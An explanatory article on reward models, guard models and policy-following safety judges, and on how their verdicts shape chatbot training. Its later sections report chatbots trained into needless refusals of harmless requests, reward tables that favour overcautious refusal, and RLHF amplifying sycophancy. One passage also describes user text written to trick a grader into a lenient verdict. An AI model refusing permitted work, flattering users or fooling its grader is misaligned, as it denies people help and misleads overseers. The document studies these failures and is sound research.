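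GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each text had each of 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The others, which the researchers call spoiler features, were things a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. The researchers then fitted a regression:

reward = α + β₁F₁ + … + βₖFₖ + ε

Each F is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, α accounts for the effect of the particular prompt, and ε is the residual. The coefficient β is the feature imprint, an estimate of how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

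Before the model was trained on Anthropic's data, harmlessness had an imprint of −0.85, so harmless texts scored lower. After training, its imprint was 2.09, on a scale where scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model had learned from the labels much of what their collectors wanted, but it still scored fluent writing higher.

The trained model gave the higher score to the reply that humans preferred in 74% of pairs, up from 57% for the earlier model. In the other 26%, it gave the higher score to the reply that humans had rejected, which the researchers call alignment resistance. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier model had agreed with the humans but the trained model did not.

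The 26% doesn't show how often the reward model was wrong. GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where it did see one, it agreed with the human raters on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the humans did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both ranked the other way. These numbers could arise because many of the disputed human labels are noise, which no model should learn, or because GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models picked up similar ideas of harm from similar text and the raters had a different idea. Revel and colleagues also found that some of the feature labels changed when another language model replaced GPT-4 Turbo.

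They tested tone separately by having a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell by 3 percentage points, and sentiment was the only significant cause. When the preferred reply became less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model switched to favoring the rejected reply rose by about 12 or 13%. The effect is small, but raters who were asked about harm presumably would not want sentiment to affect the result at all.

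### Separate scores for separate qualities

A developer might try to make the learned policy easier to read by training a separate score for each quality. ArmoRM, the model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built, has 19. It learns from ratings instead of comparisons, so it keeps the size of differences, and it combines the scores as

R = Σ gᵢ · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity)

The weights gᵢ depend on the user's prompt. The subtraction is there because most of the scores rose with reply length, regardless of the quality they were supposed to measure.

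The names of ArmoRM's 19 scores don't fully describe what the scores measure. Two are for helpfulness, one from 200 human annotators in the United States and one from GPT-4, and the developers kept them separate because the judges had followed different rubrics. Only one score is explicitly for safety, and it comes from the safe-or-unsafe labels in BeaverTails. A small network, trained on further comparisons, sets how much that score counts for a given prompt. The list of scores contains no written rule for when safety outweighs helpfulness.

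Some evidence suggests that such qualities overlap inside reward models. Nadaf represented four of them as directions in a model's internal numbers and measured the cosine between each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork, a reward model that gives a single score. In Skywork, adding either a "confidence" or a "hedging" direction raised the reward by a similar amount. Confident and hedged replies are near opposites, so the two directions probably share a large component that means something like "a better reply".

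This is a small study by one researcher, and it didn't compare all 19 of ArmoRM's scores. Some overlap is also expected, since *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that better replies tend to improve on several qualities together. Still, a developer who raises the weight on "safety" should check what else that rewards.

How to combine the scores is another policy choice. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, found that safety rules with widely spread ratings (high entropy) were generally worse at identifying the replies people preferred. Their method gives those rules less weight and beat several alternatives on a standard benchmark's safety tasks. But an important rule can still predict general preferences badly, and this method would reduce its influence without anyone deciding that it was unimportant.

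### Different policies in public guard models

Developers who download a grader instead of training their own get the categories chosen by whoever built it. In the original Llama Guard, advice on break-ins belongs under criminal planning, which includes theft. ShieldGemma's main categories are sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Burglary fits none of these well, since "dangerous content" covers harm to oneself or others, such as instructions for suicide or explosives. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has broad categories for privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

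Matching the category names wouldn't make the policies equal. Inan and colleagues observe that two policies with the same categories can have different thresholds for a violation.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, had Llama Guard 3 (a later version), the smallest ShieldGemma and WildGuard judge the same replies. The replies came from five open chatbots, which received 346 harmful questions with and without Wikipedia articles to draw on. These are some of the shares of replies that each guard model flagged:

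| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Property crimes | 13.0% | 6.5% | 21.5% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Suicide | 11.8% | 22.5% | 18.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

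The totals look similar, but the two guard models differ widely on some topics. ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing about fraud, which could be because it has no category for it. It also flagged about twice as many replies on chemical weapons as Llama Guard did, and a missing category can't explain that difference, since Llama Guard 3's policy covers such weapons too. The study has no human verdicts on these replies, so it can't show which guard model was closer to right.

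Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two raters, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. Human annotators don't necessarily agree with each other much more. *WildGuard* (2024) reports Fleiss' kappas of 0.55, 0.72 and 0.50 among the annotators of its test set on three labelling tasks, though they labelled different material.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a reply as unsafe if at least two of the three guard models flagged it. For most subjects, this works as a majority vote. For fraud, ShieldGemma labels nearly every reply safe, so a reply counts as unsafe only if both of the other models flag it.

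## Giving the grader a written policy at run time

An operator whose guard model has no category for fraud can collect fraud labels and retrain the model. Alternatively, the operator can use a grader that takes the written policy as input along with each item. To cover fraud, the operator then adds a paragraph to the policy, and the change can affect the next verdict. The size of the effect depends on how closely the grader follows the new text rather than what it learned in training.

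### Graders built to read a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two graders that anyone can download, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a text, and returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could write its own policy on posts about cheating, or a review site could write one on fake reviews.

Human judgments still shape these graders. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts applying a policy. So the experts' understanding of a term such as "instructions" could carry over to policies they never read.

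OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold labels under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3% of items and the smaller on 43.6%. The general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32%, OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

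These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy. If each item had five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would get all five right on only about 47% of items. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't work out the accuracy on a single one.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning through a policy is also too slow and expensive to use on everything on a large platform. How a grader receives the policy can add to the expense. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a test on posts from the social network Bluesky, a guard model called Shieldstral needed ten calls per post, each containing the whole policy and a question about one category of harm.

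In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. This saves money, but part of the decision still depends on the fixed policy the small classifiers learned. If OpenAI banned something they had never learned to detect, it would not reach Safety Reasoner.

An operator can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning for clues about which clause caused a strange verdict. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the supplied policy, so it isn't a reliable record of the cause.

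The policy also shares a prompt with text from people who may want to get around it. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for graders of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy in a developer message and the conversation in a user message. OpenAI trained the models to put the developer's instructions first. One test measured how well they resisted user messages designed to trick them into producing a phrase the developer had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the model it was built from, and the smaller scored 0.44, compared with 0.66. This was a chat test, and OpenAI doesn't recommend these models for chat. Still, an operator should check what happens when a post includes a sentence such as "This post complies with the policy."

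### Training data generated from rules

A developer can also use written rules to generate the training data. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes a family of graders for text and images from the Chinese company Ant Group. Part of the training data pairs the same content with different policies. For instance, a text that breaks a rule is labelled unsafe, but the same text is labelled safe when the rule includes an exemption for it. A model that had only memorised which texts are unsafe would get such examples wrong.

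Language models did most of the labelling. For new rules, one model proposed a rule and the label it should produce, and other models checked both. Using models this way replaces the raters' reading of the policy with the models' own, which could be consistently wrong in places.

The SingGuard Team tested SingGuard on 2,000 examples. When a new rule banned content that had been safe, SingGuard gave the right verdict 57.0% of the time, compared with 38.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. When the policy no longer covered content that had been unsafe, SingGuard was right 72.2% of the time and the Qwen model 73.8%. The training seems to have helped with new bans but not with new permissions. SingGuard's figures are for its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one and takes about 7 seconds per item. Its fast mode takes less than half a second, but was right 54.2% of the time on new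 bans and 68.0% on new permissions.

A more recent grader performs well with long policies. With 51 to 100 rules in the prompt, the largest model in *AdaGuard* (2026) classified 88.4% of items correctly and identified the exact set of violated rules in 77.2%.

### Steerability

A judge's verdicts can match a policy even if the judge isn't following it, since most companies forbid similar things. To test whether judges were following the policy, Alloula and colleagues changed it and counted how many verdicts changed with it. Ten of their 13 judges were general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-20b, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command A, Command R, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three were Llama Guard 4, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

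The main dataset contains 779 user prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Annotators recorded whether each prompt mentioned one of five sensitive topics and how severe the mention was. The researchers could then work out the correct label under any policy based on topic and severity, without collecting new labels.

Under the basic policy, only severe content is unsafe. Statistics on self-harm count as low severity, so a student's request for them would be safe. Under one altered policy, every mention of self-harm is safe and every mention of sexual content is unsafe. Under the other, any mention of the five topics is unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm.

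The researchers define steerability as

Steer = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)]

Here f(xᵢ | s) is the verdict on item i under the original policy s, s′ is the altered policy, and N is the number of items. The bracket is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. The formula doesn't measure whether a change is correct, so a judge that answered at random would look very steerable. For this reason, the researchers also measured accuracy and compared the number of changes with the number the new policy required.

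Removing the basic policy from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. Under the altered policies, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on the 779 prompts, but they changed about 5%, and accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

One possible explanation is that the judges can't follow unusual instructions. The researchers tested this with an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges scored above 95% on a set of texts about sports and school subjects, so they could follow a strange rule when it didn't involve their usual idea of safety. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse, probably because their training as safety graders had made their boundary between safe and unsafe harder to change. The researchers then applied the sports policy to ordinary harmful prompts, which are all safe under that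 policy. Most judges labeled them safe, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya got between 15 and 45% wrong.

Removing the words "safe" and "unsafe" also helped. Steerability more than doubled when the researchers asked the judges to sort prompts into "category 1" and "category 2" under the same altered policies. This suggests that the judges could apply much of the policy but kept using the meaning of "unsafe" they had learned in training, somewhat as a reward model can keep some of its base model's values.

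Relabelling raised average accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across the datasets and altered policies, but it isn't a dependable fix. In one of the other two, where the judges assessed chatbot replies under the policy that banned any mention, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing. The new prompt also spelled out, topic by topic, which content belonged in each category, so some of the gains may come from its clearer layout.

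GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no clear relationship with accuracy under the ordinary policy, so an operator can't find a steerable judge by picking the one with the best benchmark score.

The judges used new facts more readily than they followed new rules. A short explanation of unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score by 0.06 on English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. An operator may therefore get more from adding a glossary to the prompt than from reversing a rule.

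*LPG* (2026) reports experiments that removed rules instead of rewriting them. When the models had no policy, their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points because they labeled nearly everything safe. This differs from the result in Alloula and colleagues' study, perhaps because the rules in *LPG* covered conduct that the models wouldn't have flagged on their own.

When the researchers removed only the rule that an item had broken, the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to that verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a grader specialised in checking text against supplied rules, switched in only 36%, so even a grader built for this purpose can keep enforcing a rule after the operator deletes it.

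### Sensitivity to wording

A judge may also respond to policy changes that shouldn't matter. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this on records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as posting online or handling a user's data. The four main judges were small, cheap models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They later added the larger GPT-5.6-sol.

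In one experiment, each judge assessed 200 records under strict and lenient policies covering the same six kinds of misconduct. The strict policy used terms such as "must not" and told the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, while the lenient one used terms such as "should avoid" and told it to lean towards "safe". Among the four main judges, switching from strict to lenient changed between 32 and 71% of each judge's verdicts, and only one of the 398 changes was towards "unsafe".

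A change in the right direction can still be a mistake. About 150 of the 200 records were "clear", meaning that human annotators had given them the same label under both a strict and a lenient standard. The judges changed their verdicts on 30 to 68% of these records. The annotators' standards differed from those in the judges' prompts, so these rates don't directly measure error, but they suggest that some judges reacted too strongly to the general tone of the policy.

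In the other main experiment, the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. They changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers measured this chance variation and subtracted it:

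extra changes = changes after rewording − changes on identical reruns

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, with 9.1% extra changes. Weng and colleagues give this as the maximum, but their results show 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash after changes in sentence structure.

In one record, an agent republished material from a public health website, and the human annotators called this safe under both standards. DeepSeek-V3.2 also called it safe in all three runs when given the original policy, and again when the policy was in the passive voice. When synonyms replaced some of the policy's words, it called the same act unsafe because the agent hadn't checked the copyright, even though the new wording was no stricter about copyright.

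### The Policy Invariance Score and the Judge Card

Weng and colleagues combine their results in a Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4Δ + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U])

Δ is the rate of extra changes after rewordings with the same meaning, set to zero if negative. R is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the right direction. U is the share of changes in the rewriting tests that occur on clear records after a rewording with the same meaning. For GPT-5.4-mini, Δ is 0.011, R is 0.992 and U is 0.18, which gives a score of 0.70.

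| Judge | Changes on identical reruns | Extra changes after equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 0.03–0.41 |

The result for Gemini 3 Flash is a range because many of its answers weren't in a readable format. The low end is the result if each unreadable answer to a reworded policy counts as a changed verdict.

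GPT-5.6-sol's score of 0.54, which Weng and colleagues label "fragile", is weak evidence that it misreads policies. Rewording changed its verdicts no more often than chance did, and all 118 of its strict-to-lenient changes went in the right direction. It loses points only because U was 31%, and the formula doesn't correct U for chance. Three of the five kinds of rewriting in the test preserved the meaning, and two thirds of the records used to calculate U were clear for this judge. If its changes were pure noise, spread evenly, about 3/5 × 2/3 = 40% of them would count towards U, which is more than the observed 31%. GPT-5.6-sol does change its verdict on about 6% of identical reruns, which is a separate problem.

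The judges' ranking also depends on the policy. Of the four main judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra changes under the first policy but the most (6.1%) under a second. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 in a later repeat of the original test, possibly because the provider had updated the model.

For these reasons, Weng and colleagues propose publishing a Judge Card with the score. It records the model version and test date, the policy and data, the model settings, the number of reruns, unreadable answers, and the results behind each part of the score. A reader who thinks the weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 are wrong can recalculate the score without repeating the test. The card would be more useful if it also reported how often the judge follows a reversed rule, which the score doesn't measure.

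### Why the studies seem to disagree

Alloula and colleagues found judges that barely responded to a new policy, while Weng and colleagues found judges that changed up to 71% of their verdicts. These results aren't directly comparable. Alloula and colleagues moved from an ordinary policy to an unusual one and knew how many verdicts should change. Weng and colleagues compared two opposing policies and didn't establish how many verdicts should change. The studies also had no model in common, and one used prompts from people while the other used records of agents' actions.

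How well a judge follows a written policy probably depends most on the kind of change the policy makes. A judge can become stricter by moving a single cutoff, without changing how it ranks items from harmless to harmful. A policy that makes all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe requires a different ranking. This doesn't fully explain the failures, because the judges also struggled with Alloula and colleagues' other altered policy, which was simply much stricter. But that policy required them to label requests for help and neutral information as unsafe, and their safety training had presumably taught them to allow both. An operator can reasonably expect a judge to become somewhat stricter or more lenient on request, but shouldn't assume that it will reverse a widely shared rule.

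Developers have released stronger models since these tests. GPT-5.6-sol's results suggest that models may become less sensitive to wording as they improve, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Weng and colleagues also didn't test it on reversed categories.

### Choosing between a fixed and a supplied policy

A trained guard model with a fixed policy is a sensible first choice if the policy rarely changes, traffic is heavy, and the developer has tens of thousands of reliable labels. A supplied policy makes more sense if customers need different rules, the rules change often, or labels are scarce. In the second case, the developer should test the judge before relying on it:

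1. Write the real policy and a second version that reverses one or two contested clauses. For the clause on break-ins, the second version could ban general explanations of how burglars get in.
2. Have staff label a few hundred items under both versions, including at least 100 whose label changes. With 100 such items and a success rate of 60%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Old benchmark labels won't do without checking, because, as *CourtGuard* (2026) points out, each benchmark has its own definition of harm.
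3. Run the judge with each version and with no policy. For items whose label changes, count a success only if both verdicts are right, as *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does for images. A judge that always says "unsafe" would be right half the time under ordinary scoring, but gets no credit here.
4. Repeat the test with identical prompts and then with harmless rewordings, and compare how often the verdicts change.
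5. If the judge ignores the reversed clauses, try neutral category names, a reasoning mode or another model. If none of these works, collect labels under the real policy and train a guard model on them.
6. If the judge passes, record its exact version and repeat the test whenever the model or the policy changes.

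## Using the grader's scores to train a model

If a developer trains a chatbot on a grader's verdicts, a wrong verdict can change how the chatbot answers every similar request, whereas in filtering it would wrongly block or release only one reply. Training also leaves no blocked message to show where the change came from.

### From verdict to training signal

The simplest method is to filter the training data. A model writes many replies, the developer deletes those that the grader marks unsafe, and the chatbot learns to imitate the rest. This can remove a whole kind of answer. Suppose half of the replies to questions about fasting give facts and the other half only tell the user to see a doctor. If the grader marks the factual ones unsafe, the chatbot trains only on replies that tell the user to see a doctor.

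In reinforcement learning, the grader's output is used as the reward. This can be a verdict converted to 1 or 0, the probability the grader assigns to "safe", or a reward model's score.

A developer can also leave safety out of the reward and score unsafe responses separately. Training then makes the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping its average score for unsafe responses under a set limit.

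### How training amplifies a majority

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the base model, which here means the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model, base model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best possible solution has an exact form:

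π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives reply y to prompt x, and r is the grader's score. Z(x) is the sum of the top line over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β means training pushes harder towards high scores. Some texts define β the other way round. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses exp(r/β), so a larger β there means a weaker push.

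Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits this split scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 points. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5. If A and B are the only possible answers, the trained model gives A this often:

| β | Base model gives A 50% of the time | Base model gives A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
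| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |

If the base model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, the chatbot's answers match the raters' split. If β is 10, the chatbot gives the answer that 40 raters preferred less than 2% of the time. Even if the raters had split 55 to 45, it would give A 88% of the time at that setting. The effect can be stronger if the engineer trained the reward model on majority votes, because that widens the gap between the scores.

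With no penalty, the optimal policy is to give the top-scoring answer every time, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse. Something similar happens without any training if the developer has the base model write N replies and shows the user the highest-scoring one. If the base model writes A half the time, the user sees A 97% of the time with five replies. Only the order of the scores matters here, so a 51–49 split among raters has the same effect as a 99–1 split.

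Real training only approximates the formula, and real prompts have far more than two possible answers. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that a trait becomes more common if it correlates positively with exp(β · r) among the base model's replies. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In their experiments, reward gaps often favoured agreement, and reward gaps shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

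Whether amplification is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If the 60 raters applied a written rule correctly and the other 40 misread it, the developer should welcome the 98%. But if the raters were giving their own opinions, the chatbot now behaves almost uniformly on a question that divided them, probably without anyone having decided that it should.

### Training on different groups' ratings

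Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much differences between raters carry over into a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 pairs of prompts and replies all concerned gender. An uncensored model wrote the replies, and for some of them it was given instructions, for example to answer as a believer in patriarchy.

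The researchers mostly used direct preference optimisation, which raises the chatbot's probability of the reply that people rated higher, relative to the one they rated lower, and they did not train a separate grader. In theory, direct preference optimisation aims at the same solution as the formula above but avoids any errors a grader would add. They tuned seven small open models without the usual safety restrictions and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

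In the first experiment, each group contributed the same number of ratings. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. Models tuned on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black raters' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those tuned on men's. (These figures are from the paper's introduction; the results section has 4.9, 4.6 and 3.5.) Tuning on either emotional awareness or toxicity had no significant effect on the other.

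Since the datasets were equal in size, the amount of data can't explain these differences. They are still hard to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect its own policy. A higher score for emotional awareness may only mean that liberal and White raters prefer the kind of replies GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The researchers checked its scores against two experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement. Averaging over many replies would largely cancel out random errors, but it would not remove a bias toward the replies those raters prefer.

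Another experiment compared ways of handling disagreement. All of them reduced toxicity, measured from 0 to 1, compared with the untuned models:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each item, rounded | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each item | 0.146 |
| Only items with full consensus | 0.039 |

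Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a safety signal that majority votes and consensus filters suppress. The data don't support this very well, because the training sets differed in size. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 items, so the consensus set must have had only about 260. A model tuned on so few examples might barely change even if every label were perfect.

Majority voting may have done worse than averaging because it works badly on a five-point scale with about three raters per item. If three people answer 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, but no rating has a majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. This would also explain why majority voting did hardly better than using one person's rating. The amount of data can't explain the gap, since both methods give one label per item. Loss of disagreement is a less likely explanation, because averaging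 loses it too and did almost as well as keeping every rating.

The same problem affects the comparison of rating scales. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a binary version by 0.198. The binary version excluded every neutral rating, so it had less data as well as less detail.

Finally, they trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together. Direct preference optimisation reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. Group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that used the ratings as rewards, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.029. Training on toxicity alone had reduced it by 0.243, so adding the second aim shrank the improvement in toxicity by about a third.

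The study gives developers who collect graded ratings a good reason to keep or average them instead of taking a vote. It doesn't show that a developer with safe-or-unsafe labels would get a safer chatbot by keeping the dissenting ones. Its prompts were about gender and were given to unrestricted models, so the results can't show what would happen with questions about drugs or break-ins.

### Needless refusals

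A refusal is nearly always safe, so a grader that scores only safety gives it full marks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which the guard model's verdict was the only reward used to train a chatbot. The chatbot's refusal rate on a test set rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, and the share of its replies that WildGuard judged safe rose from 64.7% to 100%.

The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, but the report gives only one refusal rate. If that rate covers the whole set, the chatbot refused about 2,135 prompts. Only 2,000 prompts were harmful, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones, or 64%.

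Ordinary capability tests would hardly have revealed this. The chatbot's score on a mathematics competition rose from 19.1 to 19.5, and its win rate on a general chat benchmark fell from 9.5 to 8.5.

The Qwen Team then tried a reward that starts from a helpfulness score but caps unsafe replies at −10 and refusals at −5. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still classified 98.1% of replies as safe. A larger Qwen model classified only 86.5% as safe, so the result depends a good deal on whose safety policy the grader applies. The reward also penalised refusals of dangerous requests, so the chatbot had to learn safe replies that weren't refusals, such as explaining a risk or suggesting an alternative. That may be good design, but it is a choice about how to respond to people who ask for harmful things.

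The numbers in a reward table can contain a policy that nobody wrote out in words. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a deliberately lopsided example:

| Type of request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Refusing an ambiguous request always scores 1.5 points higher. If the chatbot can't tell whether a request is risky or benign, and the chance that it is risky is q, refusing has the higher expected reward when 3q − 1.5(1 − q) > −3q + 1.5(1 − q), which simplifies to q > 1/3. So under this table the best strategy is to refuse many requests that are probably harmless. Another version in the same study scores refusing an ambiguous request at −0.2, which removes that incentive.

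A grader can also be too strict about one clause of a safety policy. Suppose it has learned to flag any mention of self-harm without a helpline number. A chatbot trained on its verdicts might add the number to every response, including a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, or refuse to give a student self-harm statistics for an essay. The student would find the chatbot overcautious, but the developer may see an excellent safety score if the same grader is also used in the safety tests.

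### A cost with a limit

The hybrid reward has fixed penalties, which somebody has to guess in advance. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lets the size of the penalty change during training. Crowdworkers ranked replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each reply safe or unsafe, with instructions to mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

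Crowdworkers agreed somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The safety data train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful replies a higher number. Its loss includes the usual Bradley–Terry comparison, plus a term that compares each reply with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe. The border has a cost of zero, so harmful replies should get positive costs and safe ones negative costs. The cost model therefore has a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable replies, which a plain Bradley–Terry reward model lacks.

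Training then solves

maximise: average R, subject to: average C + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d requires a lower average cost. In practice the algorithm maximises R − λC, where λ is the weight on safety (a Lagrange multiplier). λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is comfortably below, and a lower λ makes helpfulness count for more.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method, with new data each time, to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. On their evaluation prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human evaluators also found the final version considerably more helpful in head-to-head comparisons. The researchers then compared the method's adjustable weight on safety with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Fixed weights of 5 or more improved safety but reduced helpfulness, and weights of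 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced safety. The two weights between 0.5 and 5 also did worse than the adjustable weight.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns models that handle images, also reports trouble with fixed weights. In early experiments, the penalties for unsafe replies and needless refusals had similar weights, and the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers stopped the swings by giving safety much more weight.

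*Safe RLHF*'s weak point is that its limit applies to the average cost, so a chatbot could satisfy it while still giving some very harmful replies. For example, if nine replies have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies the limit when d is 0. The researchers started from a stricter condition, under which no reply may have a positive cost, but found it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. The limit also depends on where the cost model puts zero. If the crowdworkers were too strict, some acceptable replies will have a positive cost, and λ will push the chatbot away from them.

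### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI tried to remove most human safety labels from the process. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes problems with these labels. In one experiment, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which is little use to people elsewhere. Labels also go out of date when the policy changes, and new ones are expensive.

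The worst failure came from a gap in the annotators' instructions. After the first training run on human labels, the chatbot refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. The instructions asked for varied replies but didn't say how many harmless requests should include a refusal as an example of a bad reply, and only a third did. The reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training data. The chatbot's refusals therefore didn't necessarily reflect the annotators' preferences. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a refusal, ranked as a bad reply, to the data for every harmless request.

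The alternative starts with propositions, simple statements about a reply such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental towards the user" or "complies with the request". A language model grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Rules define which combinations are ideal for each kind of request. A request for help with a crime should get a brief apology and a refusal without a lecture. A user who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a more sympathetic reply that still withholds methods, and a harmless request should get an answer.

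The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + … + w_Nφ_N

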